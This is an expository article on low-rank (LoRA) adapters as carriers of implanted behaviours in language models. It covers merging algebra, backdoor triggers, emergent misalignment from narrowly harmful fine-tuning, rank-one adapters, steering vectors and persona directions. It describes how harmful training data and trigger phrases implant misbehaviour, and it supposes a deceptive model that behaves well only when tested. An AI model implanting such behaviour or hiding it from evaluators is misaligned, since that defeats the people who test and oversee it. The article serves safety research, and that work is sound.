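# Low-rank adapters as isolated carriers of implanted behaviors

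## What a low-rank adapter is, and what "isolated" can mean

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a language model's behavior while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a substitute for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model and so requires storing a full copy for each customized version. A full copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes, and one adapter for it took up 35 megabytes. One copy of the model plus 100 adapters therefore took about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. Adapters have since become more numerous, and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes public repositories such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them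 for a wide variety of tasks.

An adapter can also carry behavior that its users would not want. Researchers have trained adapters that make a model misbehave when a secret phrase appears, and others that make it give harmful answers on subjects far from the training data, sometimes with the smallest adapter the method allows. The whole change comes in a separate file, but saying that the behavior is "isolated" in the adapter can mean several different claims, only some of which can be settled from the algebra of the method.

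### The update and its two factors

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists largely of layers that multiply a vector by a matrix. Write W for one such matrix in the base model (the pretrained or instruction-tuned model whose weights stay frozen), x for the vector that enters and h for the vector that leaves. Without an adapter, h = Wx. With one,

h = Wx + s·BAx.

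If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces the k numbers of the input to r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers. The adapter's rank, r, is the number of independent directions the update can use. Training changes only A and B. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behavior.

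The factor s is a fixed scale. In the original method, s = α/r, where α is a constant that the person training the adapter picks. The scale can be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 256 for a rank-one adapter, so s is also 256.

Training an adapter also requires choosing its target modules, the matrices that receive it. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. By default, the PEFT software library adds trainable weights to two of these, the query and value layers, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, adapted every linear layer. Depending on this choice, "rank one" can mean a single pair of vectors at one matrix in the whole model or a separate pair at each of several hundred matrices.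 *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses the second kind. Its adapter covers seven matrices in every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, but its trainable weights still number less than 0.03% of the base model's weights.

At rank one the formula becomes very simple. A shrinks to a single row a, and B to a single column b. The product Ax is then one number, the dot product a·x, and the adapter contributes

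s(a·x)b.

For every input, the adapter adds the same vector b, scaled by a·x, which can be negative. In the usual shorthand, the adapter reads the direction a and writes the direction b. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* records a·x at every token as the model runs, which gives one readable signal per adapted matrix.

Some of a transformer's matrices write their output into the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A rank-one adapter on such a matrix acts much like a steering vector (a fixed vector that experimenters add to the residual stream to change behavior without changing weights), except that its strength depends on the input. But the adapter's effect is limited to one direction only at the adapted matrix. Later layers process the added vector nonlinearly, and each generated token feeds back into the next step,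 so adding a single direction can lead to very different sentences.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that Rao and colleagues and several other groups use for misalignment experiments, illustrates how small these adapters are. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers a sister family whose architecture derives directly from Qwen2.5, lists a hidden width of 5,120 and an intermediate width of 13,824 for the 14-billion-parameter size. The matrix that maps the intermediate vector back to the residual stream therefore has 5,120 × 13,824 = 70,778,880 weights. A rank-one adapter for that matrix has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 weights, or about one for every 3,700 in the matrix. A rank-32 adapter has 606,208, still under 1% of the number in the matrix.

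A two-dimensional example shows what the adapter changes and what it doesn't. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let a = (1, 1), b = (0, 1) and s = 2. The last column of the table gives the output after merging, which the next part explains.

| Input x | Base output Wx | Number read, a·x | Adapter's addition | Output with adapter | Output after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
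| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The input (1, 1) lies along a, the direction the adapter reads, so the adapter changes its output a great deal. The input (1, −1) is orthogonal to a, so its output doesn't change. The input (1, 0) is neither parallel nor orthogonal to a, and its output changes half as much as that of (1, 1). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and ordinary inputs have no reason to be exactly orthogonal to a, so most should fall between the two extremes. We would have to measure how much the resulting small changes matter.

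### Merging into the base, and merging with other adapters

The adapter's contribution s·BA has the same shape as W, so one can merge the adapter into the base by adding the two and keeping only the sum, W′ = W + s·BA. Apart from rounding, the merged model computes the same thing as the base and adapter together. In the example, W′ has the rows (2, 0) and (2, 3) and gives the same three outputs as before. Hu and colleagues recommend merging because a merged model runs exactly as fast as an unadapted one, and they point out that anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover W.

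Someone who receives only the merged matrix W′ cannot use algebra to separate the base from the adapter, since any matrix can be written as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways. Merging may leave statistical traces, such as the intruder dimensions that Drake and Eberstadt mention from earlier work, which are strong singular directions in the new weights that resemble none of the base model's own. These traces can suggest that an adapter was merged, but they don't identify exactly which part of the weights came from it.

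Merging adapters with one another means combining two or more into one, usually by a weighted sum, and here there are two procedures that look alike and give different results. The straightforward procedure averages the products. For two adapters, leaving out the scale,

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂).

Each adapter contributes half of what it contributed alone. The other procedure averages the factors first and multiplies afterwards:

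½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each adapter's own product now has a weight of a quarter, and there are two cross terms. B₁A₂ reads from the second adapter's input directions and writes to the first adapter's output directions, and B₂A₁ does the reverse. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric" because their two halves come from different training data and their combination matches no trained adapter. The two formulas differ by −¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂). At rank one, this difference is zero only if the adapters share the vector they read or the vector they write.

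Suppose the first adapter reads and writes the direction (1, 0), and the second reads and writes (0, 1). On the input (1, 0), the average of the products adds (0.5, 0), which is the first adapter's output at half strength. The average of the factors adds (0.25, 0.25). The second 0.25 is in the second adapter's output direction, although that adapter alone would add nothing on this input. If (1, 0) represented a secret phrase, the phrase would now also weakly trigger the second adapter's unrelated behavior.

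Another problem with averaging factors is that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves an adapter's product, and so its behavior, unchanged. But if we flip both signs in the first adapter of the example, the average of the factors adds (0.25, −0.25) instead.

Horoi and colleagues therefore advise against merging A and B separately, but common software still offers this option. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* lists it as the default for LoRA, with merging the products as an alternative. In PEFT, the "svd" option combines the products and then splits the result into two thin factors again, as Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains. That split can also lose information, because by default it keeps only the highest rank among the input adapters. The sum of two rank-one products generally has rank two, so merging two rank-one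 adapters this way drops the weaker direction. Anyone testing whether a planted behavior survives merging has to specify which of these procedures they used.

Even averaging the products does not guarantee that both behaviors survive at half strength. Networks are nonlinear, so halving an adapter's update may preserve nearly all of its effect or none of it. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that adapters for different tasks vary more in magnitude than fully fine-tuned updates do, and that the larger ones tend to dominate the merged result.

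### Two implanted behaviors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a shopping assistant might answer normally until a message includes an unusual phrase, and from then on recommend a single company's products. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Because this rate covers only triggered inputs, a proper test also counts how often the same output appears without the trigger.

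Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior on unrelated questions after training on narrowly harmful examples. Drake and Eberstadt describe the experiment that established it, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, ranging from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. Drake and Eberstadt put the reported rate at roughly 20% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open Qwen model with a rank-32 adapter. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

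To measure misalignment, experimenters usually ask the model eight open-ended questions and sample many answers to each; Rao and colleagues take 50 per question, or 400 in all. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 (in some papers, above 50) for coherence. The coherence condition excludes broken text because, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, gibberish and refusals might also score low on alignment without being harmful. Under the judge's instructions in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a completely wrong answer can still score 100 for coherence if the model clearly understood the question.

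Some papers refine how they get a score from the judge's output. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) averages all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and excludes the probability of a refusal mark. If the judge puts 60% on 20, 30% on 40 and 10% on the refusal mark, the score is (0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40)/0.9, or about 26.7, and the answer falls below the line. If the score were a single number drawn from the same probabilities, the answer would fall below the line two times out of three.

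The percentage of misaligned answers depends on several choices, so comparing it across papers is risky. Betley and colleagues divide by the number of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt divide by the number of all answers. The same replication run gives 6.6% by the first method and 4.8% by the second. The choice of questions matters more. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had registered in advance. The judge seems to be a smaller problem, at least where someone has checked it. On 678 answers, Drake and Eberstadt's local judge agreed with GPT-4o about which were misaligned 97.8% of the time.

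A misalignment rate of a few percent is weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused it, unless a matched control has a clearly lower rate. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, includes an experiment with training data that expressed unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) met the definition of emergent misalignment, and after training on scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) did. Nadaf found a related problem with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but the rate was 1.8 to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the supposedly innocent educational version.

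People who study deceptive AI care where deceptive behavior sits in a model because good answers alone could not show that the model was safe. A deceptive model would answer well whenever it was likely to be under test. If the disposition lay in identifiable weights, researchers could try deleting those weights, or monitoring the value they compute and raising an alarm when it is high. Adapters are a convenient test bed for these ideas because the experimenter knows exactly which weights changed and can score a detection method against that knowledge. But a disposition that arose in ordinary training would not be confined to a known set of weights. Success with adapters is also only encouraging if the adapter contains the disposition, rather than switching on something that the rest of the model already had.

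### Three claims in one word

"Isolated" may mean that a few parameters store the implanted behavior (storage), that removing those parameters removes the behavior (removability), or that the behavior appears only on the intended inputs (selectivity).

Storage holds by construction for any adapter on a frozen base. The adapted model differs from the base model only in A and B, so these matrices cause every difference in behavior. But the 18,944 numbers of a rank-one adapter cannot contain all the grammar, factual knowledge and villainous attitudes that go into a fluent misaligned answer, and the base model must supply most of them. Nadaf brought out misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases from a model with no harmful fine-tuning by adding to its activations a pattern extracted from that same model.

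While the adapter is a separate file and the base weights are unchanged, removing it is trivial, because setting s to zero restores the base model. This follows from how the weights are stored and gives no information about the behavior. Removability becomes a substantive question when the base model can't be restored this way. Somebody may have merged the adapter and discarded the original weights. Training may also have continued after the merge, so that the matrix is now W + s·BA + D, where D is a further update learned with the adapter present. Subtracting s·BA then leaves W + D, a model that never existed during training and whose behavior nobody has tested.

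Sometimes an investigator has only a rough idea of which weights matter and edits those. Nadaf tried three such edits after training, and all three left the disposition in place. In the clearest case, it returned as readily as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the responsible activation pattern re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. This is a single-author preprint on one model, and the edits are not the same as detaching a whole adapter. Still, it is a fairly direct counterexample to the assumption that a behavior can be removed once it has been located.

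Being able to remove an adapter does not make its effects selective, because selectivity concerns what the model does while the adapter is attached. An adapter that causes emergent misalignment can be removed at any time, but until then it spoils answers to questions its training data never covered. The low-rank formula does not prevent this. The adapter's contribution vanishes only where a·x is zero, and nothing in training on harmful examples alone pushes a to be orthogonal to ordinary inputs. Training a backdoor that leaves other behavior intact would normally require adding ordinary inputs with ordinary answers to the training data. Selectivity also does not imply isolated storage, since full fine-tuning can produce a backdoor with a very precise trigger while spreading the change over every matrix in the model.

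The closest thing to general evidence on selectivity comes from image generators, and it is mixed. In *LoRAtorio*, Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025) argue that a low-rank update has a negligible effect on inputs outside the subspace it has learned. They find that an adapted model stays closer to the base model on prompts foreign to the adapter than on prompts from its own domain. But with no prompt at all, the adapted model's predictions diverge from the base model's, especially when the adapter's training data was narrow. So the adapter's effect is weaker outside its target domain but still present. Making adapters geometrically separate may not help much either. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced the outputs of merged adapters to be exactly orthogonal, but this separated the concepts in the generated images no better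 than adding the adapters together. It is unclear whether either result carries over to language models.

The strength of a claim of selectivity depends on which inputs were tested. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could then score close to zero on the eight standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contains the trigger.

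## One rank-one adapter that makes a model broadly misaligned

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter, trained on narrowly harmful advice, can make a chat model misbehave on unrelated questions. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, says that they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice, and that adding the adapter to one layer was enough.

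A rank-one adapter writes a single direction in one layer, so if one such adapter is enough to make a model broadly misaligned, many different bad answers depend on that direction. An investigator might hope to see the misalignment form by watching the direction during training. Turner and colleagues reported such a sign, a sudden rotation of the adapter's vector. Later work has confirmed that one rank-one adapter is sufficient, but not that the rotation reliably signals misalignment.

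### Reproducing the effect

Epifano's own runs are the best-documented reproduction. They use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with one rank-one adapter of 18,944 weights on the down-projection of layer 24, a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The training data were 6,849 bad medical answers and an equal number of harmless, ordinary chat exchanges. Epifano trained three adapters with different random starting values and data orders, then sampled 20 answers from each adapter to each of 56 questions that Betley and colleagues had released. On average, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, with a range of 27.6 to 29.6% across the three adapters.

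Epifano also points out that Turner and colleagues' paper gives α = 256, while the configuration they released has α = 512. That configuration uses a variant of LoRA that divides α by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank. Both divisors equal 1 at rank one, so the configuration multiplies the update by 512.

In 2026, two students on a Stanford course produced a more modest reproduction. They trained a rank-one adapter on the same matrix of the same model, using bad medical advice and α = 64. At the adapter's trained strength, 10.2% of answers were misaligned. Multiplying its output by five raised the rate to 17.5% but lowered mean coherence from 93.2 to 68.5. The students did a single training run and used a single judge.

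All these figures depend on a language model's judgment of free-form answers. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a measurement that needs no judge. The model reads a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result, and Nguyen compares the probabilities it gives to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor would give each side 50%, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave about 83% to the side that led to the harmless task. With published rank-one adapters for sports and financial advice attached, about half of this lean remained. The adapters were trained only on the assistant's answers, but their effect extended beyond bad advice to the model's predictions of what the user would write.

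Rank-32 adapters removed far more of the lean than rank-one adapters did. Nguyen warns that the two also differed in their target modules and in α, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite trend with insecure code, where broad misalignment fell toward zero as rank rose from 1 to 64.

Most of this evidence on rank-one adapters comes from one model family, Qwen2.5. Epifano also repeated the recipe on Gemma 4 12B, a Google model. There, correcting a quarter of the bad answers gave a misalignment rate 5.1 percentage points lower than deleting them did, so the adapter trained without those answers must have had a rate of at least 5.1%. Other models may well be less susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found misalignment that was consistent across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

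The judged rates are also coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the share of answers below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Epifano's three judges agreed closely, which makes it unlikely that the 28.5% is peculiar to one judge. But an overall rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviors had changed. Two rank-one adapters with the same rate may therefore have had quite different effects.

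### Bad advice, good advice, bad advice again

Rao and colleagues tested how a model changes when its training alternates between risky and safe answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with either a single rank-one adapter (α = 256) or a rank-32 adapter on all modules, using 6,000 paired safe and risky answers to financial questions. In one order, the model trained on risky, safe and then risky answers, to test whether safe training undoes the misalignment and whether the misalignment can return. In the other, it trained on safe, risky and then safe answers, to test whether safe training beforehand offers any protection.

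Training on risky answers made the model broadly misaligned with either adapter. At first, training on safe answers seemed to reverse this after about 40 of the 6,000 examples. The model then resisted the next round of risky training. If these results had held, a developer could have repaired a misaligned adapter with a few dozen safe examples and expected the repair to last.

But the safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, were longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened the safe answers to match, while preserving their meaning, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The immunity largely disappeared too, so another round of risky training could make the realigned model misaligned again.

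Answer length could have produced the first result in at least two ways. Training computes a loss on every token, so 40 long answers may provide as much training signal as 100 short ones. Long answers may also teach the model to write at length, which leaves room for the caveats that a judge rewards. The score would then improve even if the model were just as inclined to give bad advice.

The length problem does not weaken the rank-one finding, because it arose in the safe answers, and in the risky-safe-risky order the model was already misaligned before it saw any of them. Rao and colleagues report reproducing emergent misalignment, but they conclude that it is more brittle than earlier papers implied, and that claims about how permanent or reversible it is can depend on superficial properties of the training text.

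Nadaf reads the corrected experiment a little differently. The misalignment rate still falls during the safe phase, so the model still realigns, but the realignment no longer lasts. This is compatible with what Rao and colleagues report if safe training helps more slowly than it first appeared to, and only until risky training resumes. Nadaf also criticizes Rao and colleagues for showing their misalignment rates only in plots, with no percentages in the text, no tables, no repeated seeds and no error bars. Their study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the changes than for their size, and it doesn't show how often another run would change in the same direction.

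Epifano's experiments are a better test of whether bad content matters, because they control for length. Epifano had a language model write corrected answers that matched the bad ones in format and tone and were within 25% of their length. Replacing half of the bad answers with corrections lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 14.1%, while deleting the same half lowered it only to 26.3%. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice gave a rate of 29.6%, which is not clearly different from the original 28.5%, but this test could not have revealed much because so few answers were reworded.

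Epifano also tested repair by continuing to train an already misaligned model. With the number of answer tokens matched, training on corrections lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more than training on generic chat (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2 points). Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the original ones. So good advice does repair the model when length is equal, even though the 40-example repair was largely an artifact.

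Surface features still matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data from requests for advice to coding, or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment. A developer who tests one format and finds little misalignment can't assume that similar content in another format is equally safe.

### The sudden rotation

Turner and colleagues reported a sign of misalignment in the adapter's weights. A rank-one adapter writes a single vector b, so its training can be pictured as a path through a space of 5,120 dimensions. This path turned sharply during training, and they connected the turn with the onset of misalignment. In the Stanford students' summary of the hypothesis, the turn fixes the direction needed for misalignment, and further training lengthens b until the behavior becomes visible. If such turns reliably came before misalignment,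 a developer could stop training at the turn without asking the model any questions.

Rao and colleagues looked for turns by comparing the vector b at a given step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. They measured the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one from the middle checkpoint back to the earlier one and the other from the middle checkpoint forward to the later one. The cosine is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angle turn and +1 at a complete reversal. For example, if b moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the arrows are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. They left out steps where the vector had moved by less than 0.0035, because the direction of a very short arrow is mostly noise.

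In the first round of risky training, the cosine spiked at step 200, indicating a sudden turn. But the spike did not correlate with the misalignment scores, and it did not recur in the later phases, where the curve had many peaks and troughs during both safe and risky training. These swings grew larger from one phase to the next and appeared in both A and B, with both kinds of adapter. A monitor that raised an alarm at every sharp turn would have gone off repeatedly while the model was improving.

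Nadaf objects that this comparison covers one dataset and only the attention layers, with no repeated seeds, no statistical test and no estimate of how much rotation to expect by chance. No one has compared Turner and colleagues' measurement with this one in the same setup, either. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation of what Turner and colleagues saw in their own runs. They are weaker reasons to keep treating the rotation as a warning sign, because it would have to work on new training runs and it didn't in this study.

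We should also expect some rotation in any rank-one adapter because the gradients for a and b depend on each other. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output at one token, that token contributes s(a·x)g to the gradient for b and s(b·g)x to the gradient for a. Training starts with b at zero, so a receives no gradient at first, and b's initial direction depends on the random starting value of a. Once b has grown, a begins to change too, which changes the values of a·x and therefore the direction of b's updates. This can rotate b whatever the training data contain. Rotation is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless adapters trained on harmless data rotate less.

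The Stanford coursework is more favorable to the rotation. The students found a sharp peak in the size of the gradient at step 142 of 800, together with a turn in b. They also tested the model every 100 steps, with the adapter's output multiplied by five:

| Training step | Mean coherence | Mean alignment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 0.0% |
| 100 | 98.5 | 91.6 | 0.0% |
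| 200 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 5.2% |
| 500 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 10.2% |
| 600 | 69.0 | 57.6 | 16.5% |
| 700 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 17.0% |
| 800 | 68.5 | 55.0 | 17.5% |

The students place the change in behavior between steps 300 and 600, starting about 150 steps after the turn. The misalignment rate rose most in that interval, but the interval covers more than a third of the training run, so the rise was hardly sudden. Mean alignment and mean coherence both fell fastest between steps 200 and 300, when very few answers counted as misaligned, which suggests that the behavior changed earlier. Because the misalignment rate counts only scores below 30, it can stay near zero until scores have fallen a long way, and so can make a gradual decline look late and abrupt. The lag between the turn and the change in behavior therefore depends on the measure used,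 and with a single run the order of events could be a coincidence.

Another experiment by the students gives a more direct reason to doubt that the amount of rotation tracks behavior. They trained the misaligned adapter further on the model's own answers, without supplying any correct ones. The vector b rotated by 14°, and the misalignment rate fell from 17.5% to 13.5%. When they instead rotated the original b by the same angle in three random directions, the rate stayed between 16.5% and 17.5%. If the fall to 13.5% was real, the same amount of rotation can go with a change in behavior or with none. The students also tested the original adapter at fivefold strength after merging it into the base. Merging should make no difference, but they got 15.2% instead of 17.5%. The four-point fall is not far outside that variation, so it may not be real.

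Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset of misalignment without looking at the adapter's path. They trained models on insecure code for 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven such runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

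Nadaf's measurements suggest that answer probabilities start to shift much earlier. Nadaf compared the probability of a prepared misaligned answer with that of a prepared aligned one, rather than sampling answers. The gradient at the first training step predicted which questions would shift most (correlation 0.77 to 0.80), and the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. But much of this shift was not specific to misalignment, since training on the educational version of the insecure code also raised the relative probability of misaligned answers.

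Both results could hold if the probabilities drift from the start but the sampled answers become bad enough to count only later. In that case, misalignment may have no single onset for a rotation to mark. Testing saved checkpoints on questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, takes more work than reading a signal from the adapter's weights, but it measures the behavior a developer wants to prevent.

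## What the adapter supplies and what the base model supplies

A rank-one adapter trained only on bad medical advice can make a model give malicious answers about marriage, money and government. The natural explanation is that the adapter activates an ability the base model already had. If so, a simpler intervention, such as a fixed steering vector, should also produce the behavior, and blocking the right part of the base model's activity should stop the adapter from working. Researchers have tried both, with partial success.

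### Replacing the adapter with a steering vector

Two Harvard students tried to reduce an adapter to a single vector. They trained LoRA adapters on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, each applied to only one of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and tested four layers at ranks 4 and 32. The adapters on layers 21 and 41 had a large effect on misalignment, those on layer 31 a moderate effect, and those on layer 51 almost none. Rank 32 generally worked better than rank 4. Every adapter also made the model's answers less coherent.

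To extract a vector, the students ran the model with and without each rank-32 adapter on an unrelated task and recorded the activations at the adapted layer. They subtracted one set from the other, token by token, and averaged the differences that pointed in similar directions. Then they multiplied this average by a constant and added the result to the original model's activations at the same layer.

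The original model now gave the same kinds of misaligned answers as the adapted ones, demeaning women, endorsing totalitarian rule and recommending scams. But the students had to multiply the vector by 20 at layer 41, by 35 at layer 31 and by 150 at layer 21. When the vector was strong enough to match the adapter's misalignment, the answers were less coherent than the adapter's. The layer-51 vector produced no misalignment. The students compared the models using scatter plots and their own reading and gave no misalignment rates, so we can't say what fraction of the behavior the vector reproduced.

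They suggest that misalignment may be distributed over several layers, but their setup points to a different explanation. Each adapter changed only one layer, so it affected later layers only through the differences at that layer. Adding all of those differences back, token by token, would have reproduced the adapter exactly, so one layer was enough. The students lost the variation between tokens, and perhaps part of the relevant signal, because they averaged over an unrelated task.

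How much this variation matters depends on the adapter. At rank one, an adapter adds s(a·x)b. If m is the average of a·x over many inputs, we can split this into

s·m·b + s(a·x − m)b.

The first term is constant and is an ordinary steering vector, while the second varies with the input. If a·x is 9, 10 and 11 on three inputs, the constant term accounts for over 99% of the mean squared size of the addition. If a·x is −10, 0 and 10, the constant term is zero, and no fixed vector can replace the adapter.

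Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of an adapter's effect comes from the constant part of its output. They trained rank-8 adapters on 18 language models, for 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 9 behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona. They then replaced the adapter's output at each matrix with its average, so every input received the same vector. The models kept 85% of the adapter's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviors.

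Models kept 61% of their gain on the tasks when the adapter's constant part (its average) was removed, leaving only the variation. Two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. So the constant part is usually sufficient for the tasks, but the adapter doesn't strictly depend on it. Traits such as language and persona depended on it more, and kept only 33% of the gain without it.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found an even closer match. It took the main direction of the differences between adapted and unadapted activations at each layer, and separately trained a vector to raise the probability of the target answers. Both kinds of vector captured the full trained behavior in every setting tested.

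These results suggest that the Harvard students' partial success reflects a limit of their method more than a limit of steering vectors. Gröger and colleagues found that a constant vector trained directly on examples of a behavior reached an average adherence of 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best of three standard methods of extracting a vector from activations. Their trained vectors kept at least half of their gain only when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained strength, so a vector that needs multiplying by 150 is probably not the one the adapter was supplying. But Gröger and colleagues did not include emergent misalignment among their nine behaviors, and misalignment may depend more on the part of the adapter's effect that varies than answering in French does.

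### A direction that was there before

Drake and Eberstadt looked for the switch in the model's activations. They took responses from models that insecure-code adapters had made misaligned, and sorted them into misaligned and aligned ones. Then they averaged the residual-stream activations over each group and subtracted:

p = mean activation on misaligned responses − mean activation on aligned responses.

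They call p the persona direction. Adapters trained on insecure code shifted the model's activations toward p, with a cosine of 0.11 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.15 in the model before instruction tuning. Adapters trained on secure code produced almost no shift toward it. A cosine of 0.15 is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but only about 2% of the shift's squared length lies along p. Most of the adapter's effect on the activations is therefore in other directions, which may or may not contribute to the misalignment.

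The direction also separated misaligned from aligned responses in Qwen2.5-32B before instruction tuning, with an AUC of about 0.89. This means that a randomly chosen misaligned response scored higher along p than a randomly chosen aligned one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions from four separately trained adapters gave AUCs between 0.84 and 0.93, and shuffling the labels reduced the result to chance. Because pretraining text may already include writing by aligned models, Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the direction predates instruction tuning.

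Readability is a weak requirement, though. A model that predicts the next word of novels, crime reports and internet arguments has to represent the difference between malicious and helpful text, but it can do so without any tendency to write malicious text.

To test whether the direction p has a causal effect, Drake and Eberstadt computed it in one model and added it to the activations of another that shared its pretraining but not its later fine-tuning. The shared pretraining is needed because directions in two separately pretrained models wouldn't be expected to correspond. Across three training seeds, 2.83% of answers were misaligned when p was added, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length.

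Two larger runs, with 2,000 answers per condition, show a clearer contrast. In one, the persona direction produced 71 misaligned answers, a random direction produced 18, and the recipient produced 11 with no injection. In the other, where the recipient had been trained on secure code, the corresponding counts were 67, 1 and 3. The misaligned answers came from all eight standard questions. A sentiment direction, used as a further control, gave a misalignment rate of 0.38%.

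So the effect is specific to the persona direction, but it is small. Drake and Eberstadt also had to exclude a fourth seed because its model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the average covers only training runs in which the misalignment was strong enough to measure.

The experiments also don't settle whether instruction tuning makes the misaligned persona easier or harder to bring out by injection. In one place, Drake and Eberstadt write that steering a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned mostly destroys its coherence, and conclude that the model represents the persona but can't express it. Yet their results list this same kind of model as the recipient in the run with 71 misaligned answers. In a later test with recalibrated strengths, this kind of model gave misaligned answers,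 while two instruction-tuned recipients were resistant.

Nadaf's injection experiment is stronger evidence that the base model can supply the behavior, because Nadaf found the directions without harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Only the system prompt differed, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, the four strongest directions in these differences formed what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

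Injecting the subspace at increasing strengths gave misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of responses coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any of these strengths. This instruction-tuned model did not resist the injection, but it is smaller than the models in the transplant experiment and the injected pattern was different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

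### Removing the direction

A model might be able to produce misaligned answers by one route while adapters cause them by another. To test whether a misaligned model actually uses the persona direction, experimenters remove it. If p has length one, they replace each activation h with

h − (h·p)p,

which leaves everything except the component along p.

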